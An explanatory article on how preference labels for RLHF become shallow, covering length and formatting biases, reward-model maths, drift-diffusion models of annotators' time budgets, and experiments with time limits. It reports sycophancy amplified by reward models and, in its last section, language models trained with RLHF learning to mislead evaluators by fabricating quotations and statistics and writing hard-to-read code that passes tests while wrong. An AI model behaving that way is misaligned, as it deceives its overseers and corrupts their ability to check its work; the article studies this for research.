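# Giving preference annotators more time, or replacing them with domain experts, to reduce shallow judging

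## How preference labels are made and why they can be shallow

Preference annotation means comparing two outputs of an AI model and recording which one is better. Companies that build AI assistants buy these judgments in bulk because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one.

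Annotators' judgments become training data, and the assistant learns to produce more of what they pick. An annotator who is rushed or doesn't know the subject may judge shallowly, choosing a response for its length, polish or confidence without checking the substance. Developers can allow more time per judgment or hire people who know the subject, and which of these helps depends on why the annotator went wrong. Anyone who collects such data has to decide how much time to allow and whom to hire, as the early projects that taught models to summarize text did.

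### From a choice to a score

In each comparison, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. The annotator may be a generalist, who has no qualification in the subject and is often recruited from a crowdwork platform, or a specialist, who has training or work experience in it. Both have a time budget, which is the time they are allowed, or paid, to spend on one comparison.

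*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how preferences were collected for a public Nvidia dataset. For each comparison, three to five annotators rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities. Each then chose one of seven options. Six ranged from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and the seventh marked both as invalid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

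Projects usually reduce such answers to a binary label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the other.

Training then runs in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Next they use the comparisons to train a reward model, typically another language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for a response to a given prompt. Finally they train the assistant to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

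The reward model learns from the pairwise logistic loss. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so applying it to the score difference gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would choose $y_c$. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, and Lambert derives the loss from it by maximum likelihood. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen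 score relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs the reward model currently gets wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

When annotators disagree about a kind of pair, the loss is lowest when the score gap reproduces their split. A 60–40 split gives a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. The loss doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a choice made after ten minutes with a reference book counts as much as one made at a glance.

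### What catches the eye

A surface cue is any feature that an annotator can see without checking content. The main ones are these.

- Length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule of preferring the longer response reproduces 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. A coin would manage 50%. AI models that act as judges tend to lean further: Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, found that ten of twelve such models favoured the longer response more often than people did.
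- Formatting, which covers headings, bullet points, bold type and emoji. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Where only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators took that response 65.5% of the time.
- Technical vocabulary. In the same sample the figure for jargon was 54.4%.
- Confident tone. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines this bias as a preference for assertive language even when the confidence doesn't track correctness, and lists reactions to hedged language separately.
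- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy: the response endorses whatever the prompt implies the user already believes.
- Position. In the Nvidia data annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect either that the response read last sticks in the mind or that stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.
- The opening words, which can sway a choice out of proportion to the rest.

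These percentages don't measure how often people judge shallowly, since a longer answer often does contain more. People's preference for longer answers is also fairly small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest length bias, and no single feature that could separate chosen from rejected responses.

### How a modest lean becomes a habit

Even a modest bias in the labels is enough to affect the assistant, because it is trained against the score rather than the annotators' own judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a behaviour with no value in itself can be rewarded because it usually accompanies the real goal. Lists, for example, are rewarded because they often accompany well-organised answers.

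How many points follows from the loss. Suppose two responses match in substance and differ only in that one is a list, and suppose annotators choose the list 65.5% of the time. The reward model settles on a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, about 0.64. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution of the final training stage, in which the trained assistant $\pi$ reweights the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ by the exponential of the score:

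$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward. If the starting model wrote lists half the time, the trained model writes them 65.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching the annotators. At $\beta = 5$, the same bonus raises this to 96%, well above the annotators' rate.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on agreement with false beliefs. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the selected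 response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Optimisation can therefore magnify a bias in the reward, but the bias has to originate earlier, and for a reward learned from comparisons they trace it to the annotators' preferences.

Some distortion, however, arises when the reward model is trained. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one cue while changing as little else as they could, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. Averaged over five cues, a cue's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. People mildly disliked the padding and vagueness that the reward model tended to choose. Lists were the exception, with reward models choosing them about as often as people did. Better labels can therefore remove only the part of the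 problem that starts with annotators.

### What makes a label wrong

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference judgment, and references vary in quality. The most reliable is an answer that a machine can verify, such as the result of a sum or a program that passes its tests. When there is no such answer, researchers may use their own judgment, made slowly and with sources open, or an expert's. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call an expert's judgment a "gold label" and the annotators' majority vote a "silver label". They add that annotation would be unnecessary if the truth were available for every item, so teams can only measure accuracy on a subset, and a subset that doesn't resemble the rest will miss the errors that matter. Questions of taste may have no single right answer.

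Agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response, and a team can compute it without knowing which response is better. Two annotators who always pick the longer response will agree on every comparison, including those where the shorter response is better.

High agreement doesn't show that annotators judged well, even after correcting for chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability, which is why researchers use statistics such as Cohen's kappa that subtract the matches expected by chance. But two annotators who both always pick the longer response would still get a perfect kappa. In the Nvidia project, kappa began at 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three lay far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping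 the near-ties raised it to 0.878. The remaining labels may well be better on average, but the rise in kappa can't establish that, because removing dissenters raises kappa even when the dissenters were right. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect to see it.

### Four ways to choose the wrong dose

Suppose a user asks for the usual dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. One response is long, with headed paragraphs on how the drug works and which side effects to watch for, and confidently states that patients take 15 mg every day. The other says in two sentences that patients take it once a week, commonly starting at 7.5 to 15 mg, and never daily. The short response is right, and following the long one could kill somebody, since taking the weekly dose every day is a well-known cause of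 fatal poisoning. Annotators could pick the long one for different reasons.

One of the annotators never reads as far as the dose and chooses after seeing only that one answer fills a page and the other takes two lines. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed mistakes like this to fatigue or to rules of thumb, such as judging the mood of a text by its keywords, and less often to cheating. More time can help if the annotator spends it reading, but a flat fee per comparison gives them a reason not to. Expertise doesn't help, because a rheumatologist who skips the dose judges no better than anyone else.

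Another annotator reads both responses, notices that they conflict, and picks the one that sounds more confident. Checking the patient leaflet would have settled the matter in a couple of minutes, and a longer time budget would allow for that. Expertise would also help, because a pharmacist knows the weekly schedule without looking it up.

Another annotator looks up the answer and still judges wrongly. Doctors also use methotrexate to treat choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer, at 15 to 30 mg a day in five-day courses, so a search can turn up an accurate page that seems to confirm the dangerous answer. The annotator doesn't know enough to see that the page is about a different disease. Extra time helps only if there is enough of it to learn the subject, and for most specialist questions there won't be, so this cause of shallow judging calls for domain experts.

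The remaining annotator knows the dose is wrong and picks the long response anyway. The instructions asked for the "more helpful" response, which the annotator took to mean thorough and considerate, so the wrong dose seemed a minor flaw. The researchers meant safe to act on. Neither more time nor domain expertise solves this, because the annotator has already read, checked and understood the response. A specialist can make the same choice, and may also bring their own professional preferences. Clearer instructions help, and Harvey and colleagues recommend them for labels that depend on vague guidelines or an annotator's values. They also report that managers often mistake widespread disagreement for carelessness and refuse to pay for the work, which doesn't solve the problem if the task was unclear.

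All four annotators record the same label, with the long response chosen and the short one rejected. A team that looks only at its labels can't tell which remedy it needs. Asking annotators to write down their reasons, as the Nvidia project did, gives the team some evidence for choosing one.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The cause of a mistake also affects whether pooling many labels corrects it. Some annotators will pick the dangerous response because they misclicked or briefly lost concentration. These errors are random and differ from person to person, so they cancel out. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of choosing the correct, short response, the majority of five annotators will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of twenty-five will be right 98% of the time.

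Now suppose the long response's length and confident tone mislead most generalists, so that each has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. This is shared error, where most annotators of one kind err in the same direction. Adding more labels then makes the majority vote less accurate, from 32% with five annotators to 15% with twenty-five.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for the effects of stress on annotators. Effects that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent push in one direction carries over into the reward, even if annotators don't influence one another. That stress causes such a push is still only a hypothesis, but the argument applies to any persistent bias, including one towards longer responses.

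The same arithmetic applies to a reward model, although it pools labels across thousands of different comparisons rather than many votes on one. If 90% of careful annotators would choose the short response on pairs like this one, the score gap in its favour is 2.2. If accidents then flip one label in five, 74% of the labels still favour the short response and the gap shrinks to 1.0. If only 40% of labels favour it, as with the generalists, the gap is −0.41. The dangerous response then scores higher, and another ten thousand labels from the same pool would not change that.

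## What extra time does to a judgment

Spending more time on each label might correct an error that annotators share, which collecting more labels can't do. The drift-diffusion model, a simple mathematical model from psychology, can help work out when extra time helps. It treats a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence, which a person keeps until they are confident enough to choose or run out of time. Psychologists built it for perceptual tasks, and economists later applied it to choices between snacks or sums of money. An annotator reading a page of text does much more than the model describes, so the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

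### Evidence up to a deadline

The tally starts at zero; positive values favour the correct response and negative values the wrong one. While the annotator works, the tally drifts towards the correct response at an average rate $v$, and noise pushes it in both directions. The noise represents whatever differs from one occasion to the next, such as a misread number or a lapse of attention. In practice, the noise is considerable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also match their earlier choice 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$).

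Now suppose a deadline arrives at time $T$ and the annotator picks whichever response the tally favours. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, give the distribution of the tally at that moment. With one unit of noise per unit of time, it is normal with mean $vT$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$, so the chance of a correct choice is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vT}{\sqrt{T}}\right) = \Phi\big(v\sqrt{T}\big)$$

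where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $v = 0.5$, accuracy is about 69% after one unit of time, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. The first unit adds 19 percentage points over chance, the next three add about 5 points each on average, and the last twelve add just over 1 point each. The gains shrink because the evidence grows in proportion to time while the noise grows with its square root, so doubling the ratio of evidence to noise takes four times as long. If a unit is a minute, going from 84% to 98% takes twelve extra minutes per comparison.

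Close comparisons are much more expensive. With $v = 0.1$, an annotator needs 100 units to reach the 84% that took four units before.

### A surface cue as a head start or a steady pull

In this model, a surface cue can favor the wrong response in two ways. It may shift the starting point, so that the tally begins at −1 and accuracy becomes $\Phi\big((vT-1)/\sqrt{T}\big)$. Or it may keep adding to the tally for the wrong response for as long as the annotator looks. If the real evidence accumulates at a rate of 0.5 and the cue counts against it at a rate of 0.7, the net rate is −0.2 and accuracy is $\Phi(-0.2\sqrt{T})$.

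| Accuracy after | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surface cue | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Head start of 1 for the wrong response | 31% | 69% | 96% |
| Steady pull, net rate −0.2 | 42% | 34% | 21% |

When the cue gives the wrong answer a head start, a hurried annotator does worse than chance. The real evidence offsets the cue after two units of time, and by sixteen the cue has almost no effect. Going from one unit to four raises accuracy by 38 points, compared with 15 when there is no cue. When the cue instead pulls steadily toward the wrong answer, extra time makes the annotator more likely to choose it.

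In the methotrexate example, an annotator may favor the full-page response at first simply because it is longer than the two-line one. If they can't judge the dose, they may then take each headed paragraph on side effects as another reason to trust the longer response, and rereading those paragraphs adds to that trust.

The timing of biased choices helps show whether a cue gives one answer a head start or a continuing pull, which the overall share of biased choices can't show. A head start mainly affects fast choices, while the effect of a pull builds over time and so appears in slow ones too. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, used this difference to study people's tendency to repeat or avoid their previous answer. They analysed six experiments in which people judged moving dots, visual contrast or faint sounds, and sorted each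 person's choices into five groups by speed. The bias persisted even in the slowest group, which only models with a pull could reproduce. Differences between people in how often they repeated their previous answer also tracked the strength of the pull, not the size of the head start. In five of the six datasets, the best-fitting model included both a head start and a pull.

Those were brief perceptual judgments, and the irrelevant influence was a previous answer, not formatting such as a bulleted list. Still, the result means a team can't assume that an irrelevant influence will fade if annotators get more time. The team could run a similar check on its own labels by comparing slow and fast ones on pairs of similar difficulty. If the preference for longer responses is as strong in the slow labels as in the fast ones, that would count against a head start.

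### What the annotator does with the time

So far $v$ has stayed fixed, which assumes that the annotator keeps looking at the same things. The annotator under the steady pull is right 34% of the time after four units, and four more units of rereading lower that to 29%. If the annotator instead spends those four units with the patient leaflet, the rate of real evidence rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Against a pull of 0.7, the net rate is now +0.8, and accuracy after the same eight units is 80%.

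Extra time helps most, then, when it changes what the annotator examines. Reading to the end may reveal the dose. Looking up a fact or running code brings in evidence that neither response contains.

Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer offer some indirect evidence. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three such puzzles, and a common explanation for failure is that people won't make the effort to get past the first answer that comes to mind. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on the test and found only a weak correlation between time spent and accuracy. Some people may well have spent a long time without taking the step that would have exposed the mistake. But the participants chose how long to take, so the correlation is a poor guide to what a longer time limit would do.

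### Why slow labels can be less accurate

If a team logs the time spent on each comparison and finds that its slow labels are its worst, that doesn't show that extra time is wasted, because the annotators decided when to stop. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) describes versions of the drift-diffusion model for both imposed and self-chosen stopping times. In the first, the person must choose once a set time runs out. In the second, the person keeps collecting evidence until the tally reaches a threshold at either $a$ or $-a$.

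For the threshold version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the accuracy and the mean decision time:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A higher threshold represents a more cautious person, who takes longer and chooses more consistently.

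Suppose an annotator has a threshold of 2 and judges two kinds of pair. On clear pairs, with $v = 1$, accuracy is 98% and the average decision takes 1.9 units. On close pairs, with $v = 0.1$, accuracy is 60% and the average decision takes 3.9 units. In the log, slow labels are therefore less accurate than fast ones. If the annotator becomes more careful and doubles the threshold to 4, accuracy on close pairs rises to 69%, at an average of 15.2 units, and accuracy on clear pairs rises above 99.9%. Both kinds of label improve with the extra time, but the slow ones are still less accurate, so the correlation in the log between slowness and error reflects how hard the pairs are.

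People slow down for hard choices outside the laboratory. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that chess players took longer over difficult positions and moved faster under greater time pressure.

Slow choices can be less accurate even when every pair is equally hard. If the threshold of evidence for choosing were constant, early and late choices on a given pair would be equally likely to be right. But Fudenberg and colleagues show that a constant threshold is not the best policy for someone who doesn't know in advance how far apart the options are. If the tally is still near zero after a long look, the two responses are probably about equally good, and it makes sense to settle for less evidence. When each unit of time carries the same penalty, the best threshold shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to $1/t$. Late choices therefore rest on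 weaker evidence and are more often wrong. Under an outside deadline, however, accuracy rises with the time allowed. Fudenberg and colleagues cite older experiments in which slower choices were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed.

Differences between people can also reverse the correlation between time and accuracy. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023) reports that people with higher intelligence-test scores were faster only on simple tests. On hard problems without a time limit, they took longer than others to reach the correct answers. An annotation log mixes easy pairs with hard ones and careful people with careless ones, so its overall correlation between time and accuracy could be positive or negative. Estimating the effect of a longer time limit requires setting the limit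 deliberately, as in experiments that assign time budgets.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

If close comparisons take longer, a quick choice may signal a strong preference. Several recent papers try to recover this information, which a binary label leaves out. In the threshold model, the chance of choosing a response has the Bradley-Terry form that reward models already use, with a score gap of $2av$. With a threshold of $a = 2$, annotators choose the better response 98.2% of the time for a clear pair with $v = 1$ and 99.97% of the time for one with $v = 2$, so a hundred labels for each would look almost the same. The mean decision times differ more clearly, at 1.9 and 1.0 units. Scoring each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time gives exactly $v/a$, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

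Li and colleagues used this ratio in a task where an algorithm had to identify a person's favourite option before a fixed total of the person's time ran out. Adding response times reduced the algorithm's errors, mainly when preferences were strong, and helped little on close pairs. They built the test from three datasets of human choices, but fitted the model to each participant and then simulated that participant's answers. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) built the ratio into a training loss for reward models and tested it on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images. Their loss recovered the underlying reward more accurately than training on choices alone. They also simulated both the choices and the times, using the drift-diffusion model. Both tests therefore show what the method can extract if people behave as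 the model predicts, but not whether people behave that way.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption, that faster choices reflect stronger preferences only among similar comparisons by the same annotator. They rank such comparisons by speed and train the reward model to give the faster ones wider score gaps. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data. It performed poorly with recorded times from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of AI responses with four labels each, where they grouped comparisons by annotator and text length. They suspect the recorded times were the problem, because these included the time annotators spent rating separate qualities and justifying their choices.

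Other signs of preference strength did better on the same data. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. Using the annotators' own labels of their preferences as clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to account for differences between annotators. Someone who cares a great deal and someone who barely cares can give the same label. When anonymous annotators differ in this way, a reward model fitted only to their choices can miss their average preference, however many labels it has. Adding response times makes the average recoverable. On 13,793 choices by 98 people between money now and more money later, the estimate with response times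 reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993–0.994, so response times had little room to improve it.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes models trained to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it on familiar kinds from 92.5% to 90.5%. In real choices between foods by 42 people, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen examples.

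Recorded times have helped with choices about food and money, but the one test here on AI-written text failed. One reason to expect trouble with text is that recorded time includes more than deliberation. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (2022) divides response time into taking in the stimulus, deciding, and making the physical response. Researchers often treat the time spent taking in the stimulus as constant, and for two snacks it is short. Reading two pages, however, is most of the annotator's task, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time it takes may depend on the text. A long AI response therefore lengthens the recorded time even when the annotator finds the choice easy.

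Caution can also look like weak preference, because the ratio of choice to time recovers $v/a$ and a cautious annotator has a high threshold $a$. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main analysis that everyone shares the same threshold, but they accept that in practice it may vary between annotators and over time. *ResponseRank* avoids comparing different people's speeds, but the same person's caution can still change during the day. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention wanders, which makes their times less reliable.

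The speed of a choice also doesn't show how the person made it. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) examined the practice of calling certain choices intuitive because people make them quickly. Once they accounted for strength of preference in two example datasets, they found no evidence that one type of choice was systematically faster. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017) adds that even the faster of two groups may be taking long enough to deliberate. Quick labels that favour the longer response could come from annotators who skimmed, or from pairs in which the longer response was plainly better.

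A fast choice can reflect a strong preference or mere skimming, so a training method that treats speed as strength of preference could do harm. An annotator who picks the long methotrexate answer at a glance takes seconds, while one who checks the leaflet and picks the short answer takes minutes. The method would treat the dangerous choice as the stronger preference. Comparing each annotator's times only with their own would not prevent this if the same person checks some answers and skims others. Total time can't show whether a fast choice came from a strong preference or from skimming, but a record of whether the annotator reached the end of both responses or opened a source would help.

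## Experiments with shorter and longer time limits

The most direct test of giving annotators more time would randomly assign them different time limits for comparing the same AI responses, then score their labels against a reliable reference. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from tasks with known answers, where researchers controlled how long people could spend with a text or an AI's advice.

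### Skimming and reading

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of four-option comprehension questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. They recruited 45 of the 148 people who took a qualifying test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and invited all 45 to work under two conditions. In the timed condition, annotators read the question and options without a time limit, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. In the untimed condition, they read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which they estimated took 50 to 60 minutes.

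Timed annotators answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Untimed annotators matched the reference answer 91.2% of the time, but this figure is inflated because their own votes helped set the reference. Pang and colleagues also gave 367 of the questions to new annotators, and the majority vote of three of them was correct 93.5% of the time.

Part of the 43-point gap comes from how the team chose its questions. Question writers earned a bonus when skimmers got a question wrong and untimed readers agreed on the answer, so the set contains more such questions than ordinary reading would produce. The gap is therefore a better guide to questions that skimming can't answer than to ordinary reading. On half of the final set, at least three of the five timed annotators were wrong, so a majority vote of skimmers could not have found the answer. When three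 new untimed readers voted on questions from that half, they were right 89.1% of the time. More hurried labels would be a poor substitute for reading here, because skimmers don't reach the parts of the text that contain the evidence.

Time had such a large effect partly because anyone who reads English well can find these answers in the passage. By contrast, non-experts got most of the graduate-level science questions in a test called GPQA wrong, even after long web searches.

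The untimed condition also took less extra time than one might expect. Timed annotators took 11 to 12 minutes to answer ten questions, or a little over a minute each. Untimed annotators averaged two and a half to three minutes per question, because they answered twenty questions after one reading. Preference annotators can rarely save time this way, since each new prompt usually comes with two new responses to read.

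Timed annotators also improved without extra time. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think the annotators had learned better ways to search. The team also removed 11 weak annotators, most of them early in the project, which may explain some of the rise.

### An extra minute or a few extra seconds

Most annotation projects would choose a time limit between 45 seconds and an hour. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in different pilot rounds. Crowdworkers chose between two answers to questions about passages from the same project. Accuracy barely changed, and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

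One reason may be that people didn't use all their time. In the main experiment, 194 workers had 90 seconds per question, but the median worker finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what else was on the screen. Workers earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, which rewarded accuracy but also moving on to the next question. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate.

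Nobody can read several thousand words in two minutes, so the extra minute mostly allowed more skimming. Parrish and colleagues accept that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Accuracy did improve within the same 90 seconds when workers saw short extracts that another person had picked as evidence. This supports the idea that what annotators look at matters more than how long they look.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), allowed judges five minutes. The researchers based this limit on a pilot in which three-quarters of judgments took at most 101 seconds when judges read the first arguments and at most 195 seconds when they read the passage. These times add up to just under five minutes. A team could set its own time limit in a similar way, provided its pilot annotators work carefully.

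Judges given the extracts and five minutes were right 74.8% of the time and declined to answer 8.0% of the time. When they also read an argument for each answer, they were right 72.8% of the time, which was not a significant difference. These judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers, so comparing them with the crowdworkers who had 90 seconds wouldn't isolate the effect of time.

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) gave crowdworkers in the United States and India an easier task, judging how relevant a document was to a search topic. They concluded that time limits improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds.

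Details in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, suggest another reading, that time limits may have helped by keeping workers from moving on early. With no limit, the median worker took about 13 seconds, and majority votes of five workers matched expert labels with a kappa of 0.50 in the United States and 0.47 in India. A 15-second maximum barely changed the scores, to 0.49 and 0.50. The higher scores came from an experiment that showed each document for a fixed time, so workers couldn't move on sooner or take longer. At 30 seconds, five votes reached 0.61 in the United States and 0.50 in India.

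The exact peak is less certain, because the scores fluctuate between settings and the experiment covered only five topics. Quality was lowest on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena suggests that short limits suit general topics better.

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, also found that time limits made people faster without significantly changing the quality of their judgments. People who saw a paragraph-long excerpt judged as well as those who saw the full document, and usually better. A paragraph is often enough to tell what a document is about, but someone comparing two answers about methotrexate needs to see the dose, which an excerpt might leave out. These results therefore probably understate the risk of short limits for judging AI responses.

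### Time to resist a wrong suggestion

Preference annotators also have to judge responses that confidently state something false. Experiments on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen, resemble that situation more closely.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 students with feedback, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students in four blocks, each with a different time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Each person got the four limits in a random order and couldn't move on until the time ran out.

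The researchers reversed correct AI predictions for eight of the students. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25 seconds. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree. The estimated effect is imprecise. Rejection of false predictions rose by about 1 percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

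A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The AI's mistakes occurred naturally, and one group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows participants' accuracy on students for whom the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low.

| What participants had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI prediction, 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
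| AI prediction, 25 seconds and a note that the AI's confidence was low | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction, 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Extra time combined with a warning helped, but no group received the warning without the extra time, so the warning may account for most of the improvement. People who never saw the AI's prediction did 24 points better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was still about 61 to 62% in every group, because the AI's advice helped people when it was right.

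The two experiments' results may differ because they involved different kinds of mistakes. The reversed predictions were about students whose records clearly pointed the other way, so participants who looked again could see the problem. The AI's own mistakes included predictions about students whose records were misleading, where looking again doesn't help much.

A forced delay doesn't guarantee that people think, either. Only 15 of the 47 participants in the first experiment said they frequently used all their time. The timing of the delay may matter more than its length. Rastogi and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and colleagues in which people had to deliberate before seeing the AI's prediction. An annotation project could similarly ask annotators to write down the correct dose, with sources open, before showing them either response.

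### The same limit with more persuasive answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed earlier, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that the value of a time budget can change as a model is trained. They trained two small language models against scores that imitated human judgment, then compared how well people could spot the models' mistakes before and after training.

One model answered questions from *QuALITY*, each reduced to two options, and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the passage and the model's argument. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups received higher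 pay for correct judgments.

The passage model was trained in two versions, one using a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
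|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made people approve the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs became barely more correct. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than chance, so their errors were shared.

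Training changed the models' outputs but did not make the evaluators lazier. On passages, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer with the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The original passage model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained passage model argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Before training, wrong programs had typically failed the first test.

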